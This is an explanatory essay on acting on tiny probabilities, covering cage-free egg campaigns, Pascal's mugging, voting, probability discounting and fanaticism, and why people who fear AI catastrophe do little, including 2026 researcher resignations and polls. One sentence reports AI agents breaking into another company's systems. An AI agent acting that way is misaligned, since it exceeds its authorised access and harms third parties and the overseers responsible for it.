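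The number of cage-free hens is a better test, because it doesn't depend on which companies choose to report. Šimčikas calculated that between 62% and 80% of American hens would have to be cage-free by 2026 for companies to meet all their pledges, and he thought that 18% to 26% of American eggs would have been cage-free without the campaigns. By June 2026 the American share of cage-free hens was 47%, according to Mercy For Animals' *Ten Years After Their Promises, Canada's Biggest Food Companies Are Still Failing* (2026), which also gives 82% for the United Kingdom and 21% for Canada. Comparing the midpoints of Šimčikas's two ranges, the campaigns needed to raise the share by 49 percentage points, from 22% to 71%. American farms have covered 25 of those points, or about half, which is well within the 33% to 85% that he predicted for American follow-through.

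Egg producers also predicted well. In a survey that Šimčikas cites, 31 of them predicted on average that 43% of eggs would be cage-free in 2025, though their answers ranged from 20% to 100%. Such predictions can be checked by counting hens, but AI safety researchers have no equivalent measure.

A count of hens can't show what caused the change. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* points out that companies may have made more pledges because of new laws. The European Union banned the most basic cages from 2012, and ten American states have banned such cages or restricted the sale of eggs from caged hens. Šimčikas allowed for laws in only four states, so his estimate that laws account for 18% to 26% of the growth may now be too low, which would mean the campaigns caused less of it. Advocates also helped to pass some of those laws, so attributing all the growth to laws would underrate the movement,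 even if it correctly judged the effect of the pledges.

### Whether one shopper makes a difference

Advocates also ask people to stop buying animal products, and some philosophers doubt that one person's shopping has any effect. If a shop orders chickens in crates of 25, most customers who stop buying chicken don't change its order, but occasionally one of them causes it to order a whole crate fewer.

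The philosopher Shelly Kagan argues that the expected effect is the same as if the shop had responded to every customer. A shopper who has no idea how close the shop is to changing its order has a 1 in 25 chance of being the one who tips it, and the change is then 25 chickens. For a threshold of any size n:

expected effect = (1/n) × n = 1 chicken

A shopper facing a threshold of 10,000 chickens would almost certainly achieve nothing, but her expected effect would still be one chicken. People defend voting with a similar calculation.

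Mark Budolfson, also a philosopher, objects that supply chains have slack. Shops throw away meat they can't sell, wholesalers hold spare stock, and farmers decide how many birds to raise long before anyone buys them. A small fall in sales may therefore add to the waste without changing how many birds farms raise. The chance that one purchase changes an order for 25 chickens could then be far below 1 in 25. If it were 1 in 2,000, the expected effect would be about 0.01 chickens. Budolfson adds that a shopper can't estimate this effect by dividing the industry's total production by the number of purchases, since the average can differ greatly from the effect of one more purchase.

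The economist Steven McMullen and the philosopher Matthew Halteman reply that waste costs money, so businesses watch their sales and adjust. A shop that always keeps 10% more than it expects to sell will order less once its sales fall. This slack makes the response slower and less frequent, but not smaller in the long run. If only one shopper in 2,000 triggers a cut, and production follows sales over the years, the cut has to be about 2,000 chickens, not 25.

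This reply seems right for a shopper who knows nothing about the shop's stock, but Budolfson's objection is stronger when she knows something about it. If a canteen cooks 200 chicken meals every day and always throws away 30, one person who switches to the vegetarian dish can be fairly sure it will cook 200 again tomorrow.

Even if production follows sales, the expected effect is likely to be somewhat less than one chicken. When some people stop buying, the price falls a little and others buy more. Economists measure such responses with elasticities, which give the percentage change in the quantity that producers supply, or that buyers want, when the price changes by 1%. Ignoring the minus sign on the demand elasticity:

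fall in production per chicken not bought = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

With invented elasticities of 2 for supply and 0.5 for demand, production falls by 0.8 chickens for each one that a shopper gives up.

Šimčikas's figures for California imply that a hen lays about 292 eggs a year, so someone who eats an egg every day needs 1.25 hens. If that person gives up eggs, and the invented fraction of 0.8 is right for eggs too, farmers keep one hen fewer. At 10.8 hen-years per dollar, donating ten cents to a cage-free campaign would move about one hen out of a cage for a year. The two results aren't equally good, because the campaign's hen still lives on a farm and may still suffer there. But even if the campaign estimate is ten times too high, donating a dollar a year would help as many hens as giving up a daily egg.

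## Whether a small personal chance is a reason to act

Someone who can lower the risk of catastrophe by only one in a million will almost certainly make no difference to whether it happens. The usual case for trying anyway relies on expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up. The argument goes like this:

1. The work would lower the probability of existential catastrophe by a small net amount, p.
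2. Avoiding the catastrophe would be worth an enormous amount, V.
3. A chance p of a benefit V is worth p × V.
4. Nothing else the person could do has as high an expected value.
5. People should do whatever has the highest expected value.

Therefore the person should do the work.

Suppose Farah would lower the risk by one microdoom, after allowing for any harm she might do. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, her career would save 8,000 lives on average. If she instead gave $10,000 a year for 40 years to a charity that saves a life for $4,000, she would save 100. At 0.01 microdooms, the lowest estimate from the earlier calculations, her career would save 80 lives on average, slightly fewer than the donations. Counting future generations would make V much larger, but at one microdoom her career would save more lives than the donations even without them.

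Many critics reject premise 3. Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) examines two defences of it. One is that people who take many independent gambles will probably end up close to the average result. This doesn't help Farah much, because she has one career and humanity can have at most one existential catastrophe. The other defence starts from conditions on rational preference. One of these, called independence, implies that if you prefer one prize to another, you should also prefer a 50% chance of the first to a 50% chance of the second. People who satisfy this and three similar conditions act as if they were maximising expected utility. But utility here measures only how strongly they prefer an outcome, and they needn't think that saving eight billion lives is eight billion times as good as saving one.

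### The stranger in the alley

Premise 3 can lead to absurd decisions. In Pascal's mugging, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2009 after informal discussions by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, a stranger asks Pascal for a little money and promises to use magic to give him a thousand quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal is almost certain the stranger is lying, but if he gives the promise even one chance in a quadrillion of being true, the offer is worth 1,000 happy days on average. If his probability is lower than that, the stranger can promise more. Pascal could refuse by setting the probability at exactly zero, but then no evidence could change his mind.

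A later version, by Balfour, involves human extinction. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal that a secret organisation is preparing a disease that will make Earth uninhabitable within two years. He adds that the brewery that makes one of the pub's ales is also developing vaccines and needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill. The stranger has left his wallet at home, so he asks Pascal to buy him a pint.

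Some people compare working on AI safety to buying the pint, and a high p(doom) does not refute the comparison, though others think it does. In April 2026, the philosopher Elliott Thornley used a story to explain why. At the end of time, God will toss a coin and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make it land heads if you hand over your wallet. The 50% chance of disaster is higher than most estimates for AI, but it is no reason to pay. Your reason to pay depends on the chance that paying would change the result, which is minute.

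Thornley doesn't think AI safety is a Pascal's mugging. He considers one person's chance of averting catastrophe high enough to be a reason to act, partly because almost anyone is within about four introductions of a president or the head of an AI company. That is weak support, since the same is true of a great many people who have never influenced either.

A high p(doom) is a better argument for government action than for individual action. It assumes that if the risk is high, the government can substantially reduce it. Readers who discussed Thornley's story agreed that this assumption is plausible enough to leave unsaid, since governments can regulate companies and fund research on a large scale. People who oppose such policies often doubt that the danger is real, and a well-supported estimate of 20% is a direct response to that doubt.

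### Pilots, pedestrians and voters

Gregory Lewis argues in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* that a one-in-a-million chance isn't small enough to raise worries about Pascal's mugging, because people routinely and sensibly act on chances of that size. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and an engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still rehearse engine failures in simulators and plan for one before every take-off, and this is considered sensible even though a pilot who skipped the planning would very probably be fine.

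However, pilots do this planning on every flight. If it prevented one crash in ten million flights, it would prevent about three a year in an industry with 30 million flights annually. Regulators who require it can therefore be almost sure that it saves lives.

Lewis estimates that failing to look both ways before crossing the road adds roughly an 8 in a million chance of injury each time. For someone who crosses once a day for 60 years, that adds up to about 16%. He mentions this as a problem for people who ignore small chances, because they would dismiss the danger of each crossing but not the danger of the habit. Farah's case is different because her one in a million is already the total for her whole career.

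Asteroid defence is closer to her situation, because an asteroid big enough to threaten humanity is unlikely to arrive in any given century. Lewis puts the chance at between one in ten million and one in a million per century, and he thinks most people are glad that somebody is watching for such asteroids. But those figures are for the whole risk, and one astronomer removes only a small part of it. People can also be glad that a public programme exists without thinking that anyone in particular ought to spend a career on it.

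Voting is the best comparison, because voters know that they will almost certainly not decide the election. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, calculated the chance for the 2008 US presidential election as follows:

P(vote is decisive) = P(state is needed to win) × P(state's vote is tied, given that it is needed)

A week before the election, a single vote had about a 1 in 10 million chance of being decisive in the four states where it mattered most, and a 1 in 60 million chance on average nationwide. A forecaster known as pakremp repeated the calculation for 2016 and got 1 in a million for New Hampshire, the highest chance of any state. If these chances give the average American voter a good reason to vote, then a chance far below one in a million can be a good reason to act. Lewis suspects that his own threshold is too cautious.

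A vote can have a high expected value for someone who cares about other people. In a country of 300 million, electing a candidate who would make the average citizen $1,000 better off is worth $300 billion. A 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election is therefore worth $5,000, a good return on an hour spent voting. In a larger country, each voter's chance would usually be smaller, but the election would affect more people.

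Toby Ord has found a lower limit for the chance, which the statistician Andrew Gelman presents in *A new argument for estimating the probability* (2024). It applies to elections in which one count decides the winner:

P(vote is decisive) ≥ 2q / n, approximately

Here n is the number of voters and q is the underdog's chance of winning. Ord assumes only that the distribution of possible vote shares has a single peak. If the peak is on the favourite's side, results become steadily less likely from a tie to a landslide for the underdog. A tie is therefore at least as likely as the average result in which the underdog wins. There are about n/2 of those results and their total probability is q, so their average probability is about 2q/n. (If the peak is on the underdog's side, the same reasoning gives a higher minimum.) With a million voters and an underdog who has a 20% chance, a vote has at least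 about a 1 in 2.5 million chance of being decisive.

The limit is much lower in a one-sided election. Gelman points out that the chance of a tie in California in a presidential election is far below 1 in 20 million, even though the state has fewer than 20 million voters.

People's willingness to vote is weaker evidence for Lewis's view than the calculation is. Gelman doesn't think voters turn out because of the expected benefit, and readers of his post gave other reasons, such as wanting to add to a candidate's margin of victory. Someone who votes to widen the margin isn't acting on a tiny chance.

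### When the estimate is guesswork

Almost no large election has ended in a tie, but *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred* (Gelman, King and Boscardin, 1998) showed that forecasting models can use data to estimate the chances of such events, with the decisive vote as its example. An election won by half a percentage point provides evidence about how likely ties are. Researchers have no comparable record of near misses with AI catastrophe.

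Election estimates do depend on the model. For 2024, *the value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election* gave an extra vote for Kamala Harris in Pennsylvania a 1 in 3 million chance of changing the result, and its author raised this to about 1 in a million a week before election day. A reader separately estimated a 1 in 306,000 chance of a tie there and a 35% chance that the state would then be decisive, or 1 in 874,000 overall. The highest of these estimates is about three and a half times the lowest, while the calculations for an AI safety career differ by a factor of 1,000.

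Uncertainty about the estimate is not in itself a reason to ignore it. If Farah thinks her effect is equally likely to be 10 microdooms or 0.01, she should use the average, which is about 5. Her bigger problem is that she may be wrong about whether she is helping. Some safety work may raise the risk it is supposed to lower, whereas a vote for Harris can't help elect her opponent.

People can also easily invent a probability that sounds modest. Pascal might decide that the man in the pub has a one in a million chance of telling the truth, in which case the pint saves 8,000 lives on average. But nothing supports that figure, and the real chance could easily be a billion times lower. Estimates for an AI safety career are less arbitrary because individual contributions have to be consistent with what the field could achieve. If 10,000 people can together lower the risk by 10 percentage points,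 the average contribution is 10 microdooms. For the average to be one in a trillion, Farah would have to believe that all 10,000 people lower the risk by only 1 in 100 million. That estimate would be surprisingly low for anyone who thinks the problem can be solved, but reasonable for someone who thinks it can't.

### Setting small probabilities to zero

One way to refuse the mugger is probability discounting, which means treating small enough probabilities as zero when deciding. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed it in the early eighteenth century, and its supporters have disagreed about the threshold ever since. Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, because sensible people ignore that danger. Condorcet used 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death for men aged 47 and 37. The contemporary philosopher Bradley Monton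 sets his threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion, because he treats getting at least 50 tails in a row as impossible.

The logarithmic model's estimate for the 2,001st AI safety worker was 9 microdooms, or a chance of about 1 in 111,000. Buffon would ignore that chance, but Condorcet wouldn't. If the worker multiplies it by 0.3 because somebody else might have done the job, both would ignore it.

A commenter on Kosonen's interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* defends discounting tiny probabilities on practical grounds. As a child, the commenter believed that accidentally breaking an atom would set off a nuclear explosion. Without a habit of ignoring remote possibilities, the commenter would have put a lot of effort into keeping still. People judge tiny probabilities badly, so a rule of ignoring them may prevent more mistakes than it causes.

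Kosonen considers three arguments against longtermism that rely on discounting small probabilities. Her stronger version of longtermism holds that, in the most important decisions, an act's expected value depends mainly on its effects in the far future. The first argument is that existential risks are so unlikely that we should ignore them. She replies that most estimates are far above any reasonable threshold for ignoring a risk, since even a very conservative estimate gives AI a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster as bad as extinction in the next century. One could get below the threshold by dividing the risk into small pieces, such as extinction between one and two o'clock on 4 January 2055, but the same method would make it acceptable to ignore anything.

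The second argument is that the future contains too few lives to matter so much once we ignore unlikely possibilities such as settling other planets. To test this, Kosonen compares three ways of spending $10,000 on existential risk with giving it to a malaria charity, which would save about 2.5 lives. The table shows how many future lives there would have to be for each option to do as much good as the malaria donation, and how long humanity would have to last to reach that number, assuming a population of 11 billion and an average lifespan of 80 years.

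| $10,000 spent on | Reduction in extinction risk | Future lives needed | Humanity must last |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 25 billion | 265 years |
| Pandemic prevention | 1 in 50 trillion | 125 trillion | 900,000 years |
| Asteroid detection | 1 in 33,000 trillion | 83,000 trillion | 600 million years |

Humanity can expect to last 265 years if the yearly risk of extinction is no more than 0.38%, or about 32% a century. Kosonen thinks the risk is lower, so AI safety passes her test even without space travel. But the first row rests on a guess that a billion dollars would cut a 0.1% risk to 0.099%. If the money cut the risk by only a thousandth as much, humanity would need to last about 180,000 years.

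The third argument, which Kosonen considers the strongest, is about one person's effect. From Farah's point of view, either a catastrophe will happen whatever she does, or it won't happen whatever she does, or her choice will determine whether it happens. The last possibility has a tiny probability, and if she ignores such possibilities, her work appears to achieve nothing.

### Ten thousand small shares

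To answer the third argument, Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and a large number of defence systems. Each system has only a tiny chance of stopping the asteroid, and using it has a small downside. If enough operators try, they will almost certainly succeed. But if all the operators ignore tiny chances, none will try, and the asteroid will hit.

AI safety could go wrong in the same way. Suppose 10,000 people each lower the risk by one in a million:

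10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.01, or one percentage point

Under Condorcet's threshold, each of them should ignore their share and do something else. If they all do so, the chance of catastrophe rises by one percentage point, an expected loss of 80 million lives among people now alive. The loss would be greater if returns diminish.

Kosonen suggests that people who discount small probabilities should ask whether the group's chance of making a difference is too small to count, not just their own. This wouldn't oblige anyone to pay Pascal's mugger, because he is no more likely to be honest if 10,000 people pay him than if one does. Kosonen concludes that the third argument fails either way. If people should consider the group's chance, they shouldn't ignore existential risk, and if they shouldn't consider it, discounting leads to disaster in cases like the asteroid and is therefore implausible.

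One objection is that Farah can't choose what the other 9,999 people do. If she cares only about the results of her own options, it is unclear why the group's chance should count. It is also hard to decide who belongs to the group. By Kosonen's own conservative estimate, spending a billion dollars on AI safety would lower the risk by 1 in 100,000. That is still below Buffon's threshold, so someone who used the threshold would have to include a much larger group before acting. The example of the 10,000 people shows that discounting individual effects is a bad policy for everyone to follow. But it gives Farah a reason to act only if she should do what would be good for everyone to do, or if she already judges options by expected value, in which case she doesn't need the example.

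### The costs of discounting and of refusing to

Discounting can also lead a person to choose an option that is never better than the alternative and sometimes worse. Kosonen illustrates this with two space programmes, which would make humanity last the following number of billions of years:

| Event | Chance | Programme 1 | Programme 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1% | 5 | 2 |
| C | 1% | 5 | 5 |
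| None of these | 95% | 1 | 1 |

Programme 1 is better if B happens and otherwise just as good. Someone might compare each programme with doing nothing, which gives one billion years, and ignore any gain whose chance is below a threshold just above 2%. They would ignore Programme 1's 2% chance of lasting five billion years and count only its 3% chance of lasting two billion. They would count Programme 2's 4% chance of lasting two billion years. They would therefore calculate expected lifespans of 1.03 billion years for Programme 1 and 1.04 billion for Programme 2, and pick Programme 2, even though it is worse. The threshold is absurdly high, but a lower one would cause the same problem with smaller probabilities.

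A more careful version ignores only the very best and very worst outcomes, up to a certain total probability. It avoids this mistake, but people who use it can be led into a money pump, where they pay for something they could have kept for free. Suppose Goran ignores chances below 1%, and has a ticket that gives him a 1.5% chance of a billion dollars if a coin lands heads. His overall chance of the billion is 0.75%, so he treats the ticket as worthless and pays $1 to swap it for one that pays $1,000 on heads. If the coin lands heads, a 1.5% chance is now large enough to count, so he pays another dollar to swap the $1,000 for a 1.5% chance of a billion. He could have had the same chance by keeping the original ticket, and he is $2 poorer. If the coin lands tails, he has lost $1 for nothing. Goran could avoid this by making a plan before the toss and sticking to it, but he would then have to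 turn down a trade he thinks is good.

Refusing to discount small probabilities also leads to problems. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying woman with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of ten years. Then he offers 100 years with a probability another 0.1% lower, and so on. Each trade seems well worth making, but after 50,000 of them her chance of getting any extra life is below one in 10²¹.

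Either she should at some point turn down a vastly longer life because it is slightly less likely, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity, or she should accept almost certain death for a minute chance of an enormous gain, which they call recklessness and others call fanaticism. The only alternative is to deny that a series of improvements leads to something better than the starting point.

Timidity has strange consequences. If the devil's later offers aren't worth taking because there is an upper limit to how good things can be, then enough wonderful things happening long ago in remote galaxies might already have brought the universe close to that limit, and ending extreme poverty would do hardly any good. Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) similarly warns that people who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on events they can't affect, including events in ancient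 Egypt. He thinks it is better to accept fanaticism.

That is hard to accept in practice. Harris's *Summary* gives the example of a donor with £1,500 who can either buy mosquito nets that will probably save a life or support a project to simulate brains in computers so that valuable lives can continue indefinitely. The second project is very unlikely to succeed and may be physically impossible, but a fanatic would support it if the possible benefit were large enough. Beckstead and Thomas add that a reckless person would prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however tiny, to any finite good.

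The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel offers an easier solution in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024). He regards decision theory as a tool that fails when the values are huge, and thinks people can set it aside in those cases without being irrational. This leaves open exactly where the tool fails. But Farah's argument, with a chance of one in a million and eight billion lives, is far less extreme than the devil's last offer, so she can refuse the mugger and still take the job.

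Farah would have more reason to hesitate if her case relied on the distant future. Tarsney (2023) finds that the case for longtermism looks robust for people who simply maximise expected value and don't mind relying on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. At 0.01 microdooms, Farah's career does slightly less good than donating if she counts only people now alive, so she would have to count future generations for it to be the better choice.

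### Wanting to make a difference

Some people accept small probabilities in other decisions but can't bear the risk that their life's work will achieve nothing. Philosophers call this difference-making risk aversion. People who have it will tend to prefer malaria nets to AI safety, and they may also prefer cage-free campaigns, because campaigners can see hens leaving their cages.

Hilary Greaves and her co-authors object that this preference can conflict with benevolence, because a benevolent person wants the world to go well, whoever deserves the credit. Suppose a ship with 11 people aboard is sinking, and the sea is equally likely to be calm or stormy. Hana can send one of two rescue boats.

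| Survivors | Calm | Stormy |
|---|---|---|
| No boat | 10 | 0 |
| Small boat | 11 | 9 |
| Large boat | 10 | 11 |

If Hana sends the small boat, she is sure to save somebody, either one person or nine. If she sends the large boat, she has a 50% chance of saving nobody. Someone who hates making no difference may therefore choose the small boat. But the total number of survivors is equally likely to be 9 or 11 with the small boat, and equally likely to be 10 or 11 with the large boat. The passengers should want her to send the large boat, even if they are very averse to risk.

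Greaves and her co-authors also argue that this preference can be bad for everyone if many people have it. Suppose a million donors can each either save one life for certain or take a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 2,000 lives, and their chances are independent. If they all choose the certain option, they save a million people. If they all take the gamble, they will almost certainly save between 1.8 million and 2.2 million, though about 999 in every 1,000 donors will have saved no one.

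This argument is less decisive for AI catastrophe, because there is only one event and the 10,000 safety workers can't rely on their luck averaging out over many. In the earlier example, even the whole group has a 99% chance of making no difference. But if Farah decides against the job because she wants to see results, she should recognise this as a wish about her own life, like wanting to live near her family. It may be a good reason, particularly if she would otherwise become discouraged and quit after a few years.

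### Doing one's share

Some reasons to act don't depend on the expected value of one person's effort. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that people may have a duty to do something because it is one of a set of acts that together benefit others, even if it benefits nobody on its own. Kosonen discusses several such views as ways to justify considering what a group can do. According to Dietz, a group can have a reason to act even if its members have never coordinated, and this can give each member a reason to play their part.

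If humanity has a reason to prevent an AI catastrophe, Farah has a reason to do her share, but it is less clear that her share is a career in the field. There are eight billion people and the work might need 10,000, so most people's share must be smaller, such as paying taxes that fund the research or voting for politicians who take the problem seriously. Farah's share might be larger if she has rare skills and the field is short of people, and much smaller if there are already enough applicants as good as she is.

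Nefsky thinks that an act can help to bring about a result even if the result would have been the same without it. This requires that it is still open whether the result will happen, that this depends partly on whether enough people act, and that it is still open whether enough people will. AI safety currently seems to meet all three conditions. This gives Farah a reason to join even if she expects that her own work won't be decisive, but it doesn't show that she should choose AI safety over another cause that meets the conditions equally well. Kosonen is also unsure whether Nefsky would apply the view to cases like the asteroid, in which each person has a separate small chance of success.

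Rule-consequentialists would tell Farah to follow the rules that would have the best results if people accepted them. One such rule might be that people who are unusually suited to AI safety work should seriously consider it, while others give some money or support sensible laws. A rule that everyone should do the work would be disastrous, since nobody would be left to grow food. Under the first rule, Farah would have to judge honestly whether she is unusually suited to the work.

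According to evidential decision theory, people should choose the act that would be the best news about what will happen. If a thousand students think as Farah does, her decision to join is evidence that many of them will join too, so she should count their effects as well as her own, which makes the chance she is acting on much larger. But this helps only if other people do reason like her, and she would have less reason to join if she were the only person the argument convinced.

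Parfit similarly argued that an act that harms nobody on its own may be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. An engineer who takes a job speeding up the development of a dangerous AI system can't excuse herself just by saying that the company would have hired someone else. Someone who thinks the same applies to animals could refuse to buy chicken even if the shop would order the same number anyway. People can act on this reason by staying out of harmful work, without joining a safety team or estimating their chance of averting a catastrophe. They still need to decide what counts as contributing, which is difficult for a safety researcher whose results also help an AI company sell its products.

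## Whether a stated probability is a guide to effort

People who give similar probabilities of catastrophe often act in opposite ways, and most people who say AI may destroy humanity don't seem to do much about it. Some of them are probably thoughtless or insincere, but even sincere believers would often do little, because effort depends mainly on how much a person can affect the outcome.

### Two colleagues in September 2026

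Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage that gives a language model most of its knowledge. RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* reports that he had moved to Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for caring more about safety. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* prints most of his resignation posts, in which he wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

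Leaving Anthropic after four months cost Jacob Coxon money, because staff must stay for six months before their shares vest, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* adds that he still owns shares in OpenAI, and that researchers who had quit other companies over safety typically did so after their shares had vested.

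Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic alignment lead, was replying to Coxon when he posted that the chance of catastrophe was above 10%. He agreed with Coxon about the danger and said that Anthropic was trying its best, but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to have one. He stayed in his job. Financial Express points out that the figure is Hubinger's own, not Anthropic's, and that he considers the risk from present models low. Coxon also considers it low.

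The two men therefore hold much the same view of the danger. Only Coxon left, and he is the one who gave no percentage in his posts.

Their jobs explain part of the difference. Coxon's work made models more capable, so if very capable models are dangerous, it brought the danger closer. Hubinger's job is to make the same models safer. A 10% risk is a reason to quit Coxon's job and, if the safety work helps, a reason to stay in Hubinger's. Hubinger doesn't explain in his posts why he stays, but Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives an obvious reason: he says he would quit if he didn't think his work reduced the risk.

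Coxon also disagrees with many of his former colleagues about the race between companies. He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. That assumes others will build superintelligence anyway. Coxon thinks US companies could agree to slow down, especially since July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He is less hopeful about preventing a global race, which he says may require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Someone who considers all such agreements hopeless could agree with him about the danger and still stay at Anthropic.

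At first he meant only to leave. "I thought I can't be part of this anymore," he said, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He then also began urging researchers at AI companies to demand different conditions. If he has reduced the risk, it was probably mostly through publicity, since Anthropic can hire another pretraining researcher and his posts had more than 125 million views.

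People can also campaign without resigning. The Los Angeles Times reports that employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in July urging the US government to coordinate a global slowdown. But worried people disagree about what to campaign for. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants limits on deploying models that can evade control, while Eliezer Yudkowsky wants nobody to train superhuman AI.

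### The public's fears and what people do about them

In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53% said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports this poll and asks why so many people believe this and do nothing. Of the poll's respondents who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful.

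The article's evidence of inaction is weaker than it looks. It describes a London protest in February 2026 that drew about 300 people, which the campaign group PauseAI called the largest yet on AI safety. But the 53% were Americans, and the march took place six months before Coxon resigned. The article also notes that AI was missing from a Gallup survey of Americans' worries in March, but AI wasn't among the 16 topics the survey covered, so the results can't show how much AI worries people. The article appeared less than five weeks after the resignation, which is too soon to see people change careers. The article is still right that the worry has not produced anything like a mass movement.

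The 53% is also less alarming than it sounds, because the question as reported sets no deadline. In an older YouGov poll about human extinction from any cause, 51% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely within a thousand years, but only 18% thought so for the next decade. People who expect extinction centuries from now have little reason to protest this year. Extinction also worries fewer people than some other dangers do. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found 41% concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 84% concerned about its effects on misinformation.

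A poll for Politico a few days after the resignation found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of advanced AI someday destroying humanity. SmarterArticles treats this as a rise from the earlier 53%, but the questions differ too much to show a rise. In the Politico poll, 26% of respondents chose "moderate", and someone who puts the risk at 5% could reasonably call it moderate while also calling destruction unlikely.

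The conclusions many people draw from their fears are about what companies and governments should do. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% to continue it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it. It is easy to tell a pollster this or to vote for a candidate who agrees. It is hard to say what else most people could usefully do, and giving up chatbots would barely lower the risk.

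Geoffrey Hinton compared the danger from superintelligence to a car that you wouldn't get into if someone told you it had a 10% chance of overturning, in a Guardian interview reported by 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). The comparison is a good way to explain that 10% is a lot. But a passenger can avoid the whole risk by staying out of the car, and an individual who believes Hinton's number has no similar way to avoid the risk from superintelligence.

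### An evening at Harvard

If belief drives effort, persuading people that the danger is greater should make them do more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after a Harvard event in March 2026. It tests whether their views changed, but not whether they did more as a result. At the event, Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Kestin, a physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

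The median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same band both times, 29 moved up and six moved down. The 15 who had previously heard a little about the subject changed most, with nine moving up and none moving down. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two moved down and none moved up.

The organisers also asked how confident attendees were, and whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%. Attendees could agree without committing to do anything themselves, and nobody asked what they intended to do or contacted them later to find out what they had done.

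Even the change in stated views may be partly due to social pressure. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may feel pressure to report a high risk just after hearing a speaker argue for one, although the survey was anonymous. Soares also gave the talk and helped write up its results.

Two larger projects measured attitudes in more controlled conditions. Neuroscience News describes three online experiments with 10,800 people, in which headlines about catastrophic AI made readers more concerned about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that people who read about rapid AI progress expected automation somewhat sooner, but their policy preferences hardly changed. Neither project shows whether anyone acted differently afterwards, and the second concerned jobs rather than extinction.

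### Numbers produced on request

Some people who follow surveys of AI researchers think many of the answers aren't beliefs. They describe a researcher who distrusts long abstract arguments, wants data before she takes a danger seriously, and doesn't consider extinction when deciding what to work on. If a survey asks her for a percentage, she will give one, but she had no such probability in mind before and will forget it afterwards. This would explain why the profession carries on so calmly when half of the respondents to the latest AI Impacts survey gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad.

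The public's answers support this view. When the question was asked differently, the median estimate of the probability of AI-caused extinction fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, which suggests that respondents had no settled opinion.

But people can hold a real belief before they put a number on it. Someone who has never thought about how long it takes to drive to the next town might say 40 minutes, and would be surprised if it took four hours. A better test is whether her answer fits her other beliefs and stays roughly the same when someone asks again. AI researchers do fairly well on this test. AI Impacts got a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes in both 2016 and 2023, though from different samples. Field found that experts' opinions on several related questions formed two recognisable clusters, which would be unlikely if they were answering at random.

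Many of the Harvard newcomers changed their answers just after hearing arguments that were new to most of them. People with real beliefs also respond to arguments, so these changes are not evidence that the newcomers lacked real beliefs.

The critics have a stronger case if their claim is about effort. A researcher can sincerely think there is a 10% chance of disaster without considering it when choosing a project. Hubinger works on the problem every day, while another respondent may have spent ten seconds on the same question. A survey that records 10% for both can't show which of them would act differently because of it.

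### Pensions, careers and donations

What people do with their money might be a better test of belief than what they say. *You can't really bet on doom* suggests that people who are convinced everyone will die by 2030 shouldn't be saving for retirement. A few people do behave this way. Tangermann's *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement* cites a report in The Atlantic that Soares has stopped saving because he doesn't expect the world to be around. The title of a forum post, *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, makes a similar claim about a whole organisation. These are anecdotes about unusually worried people, and worried researchers who still pay into a pension would probably go unreported.

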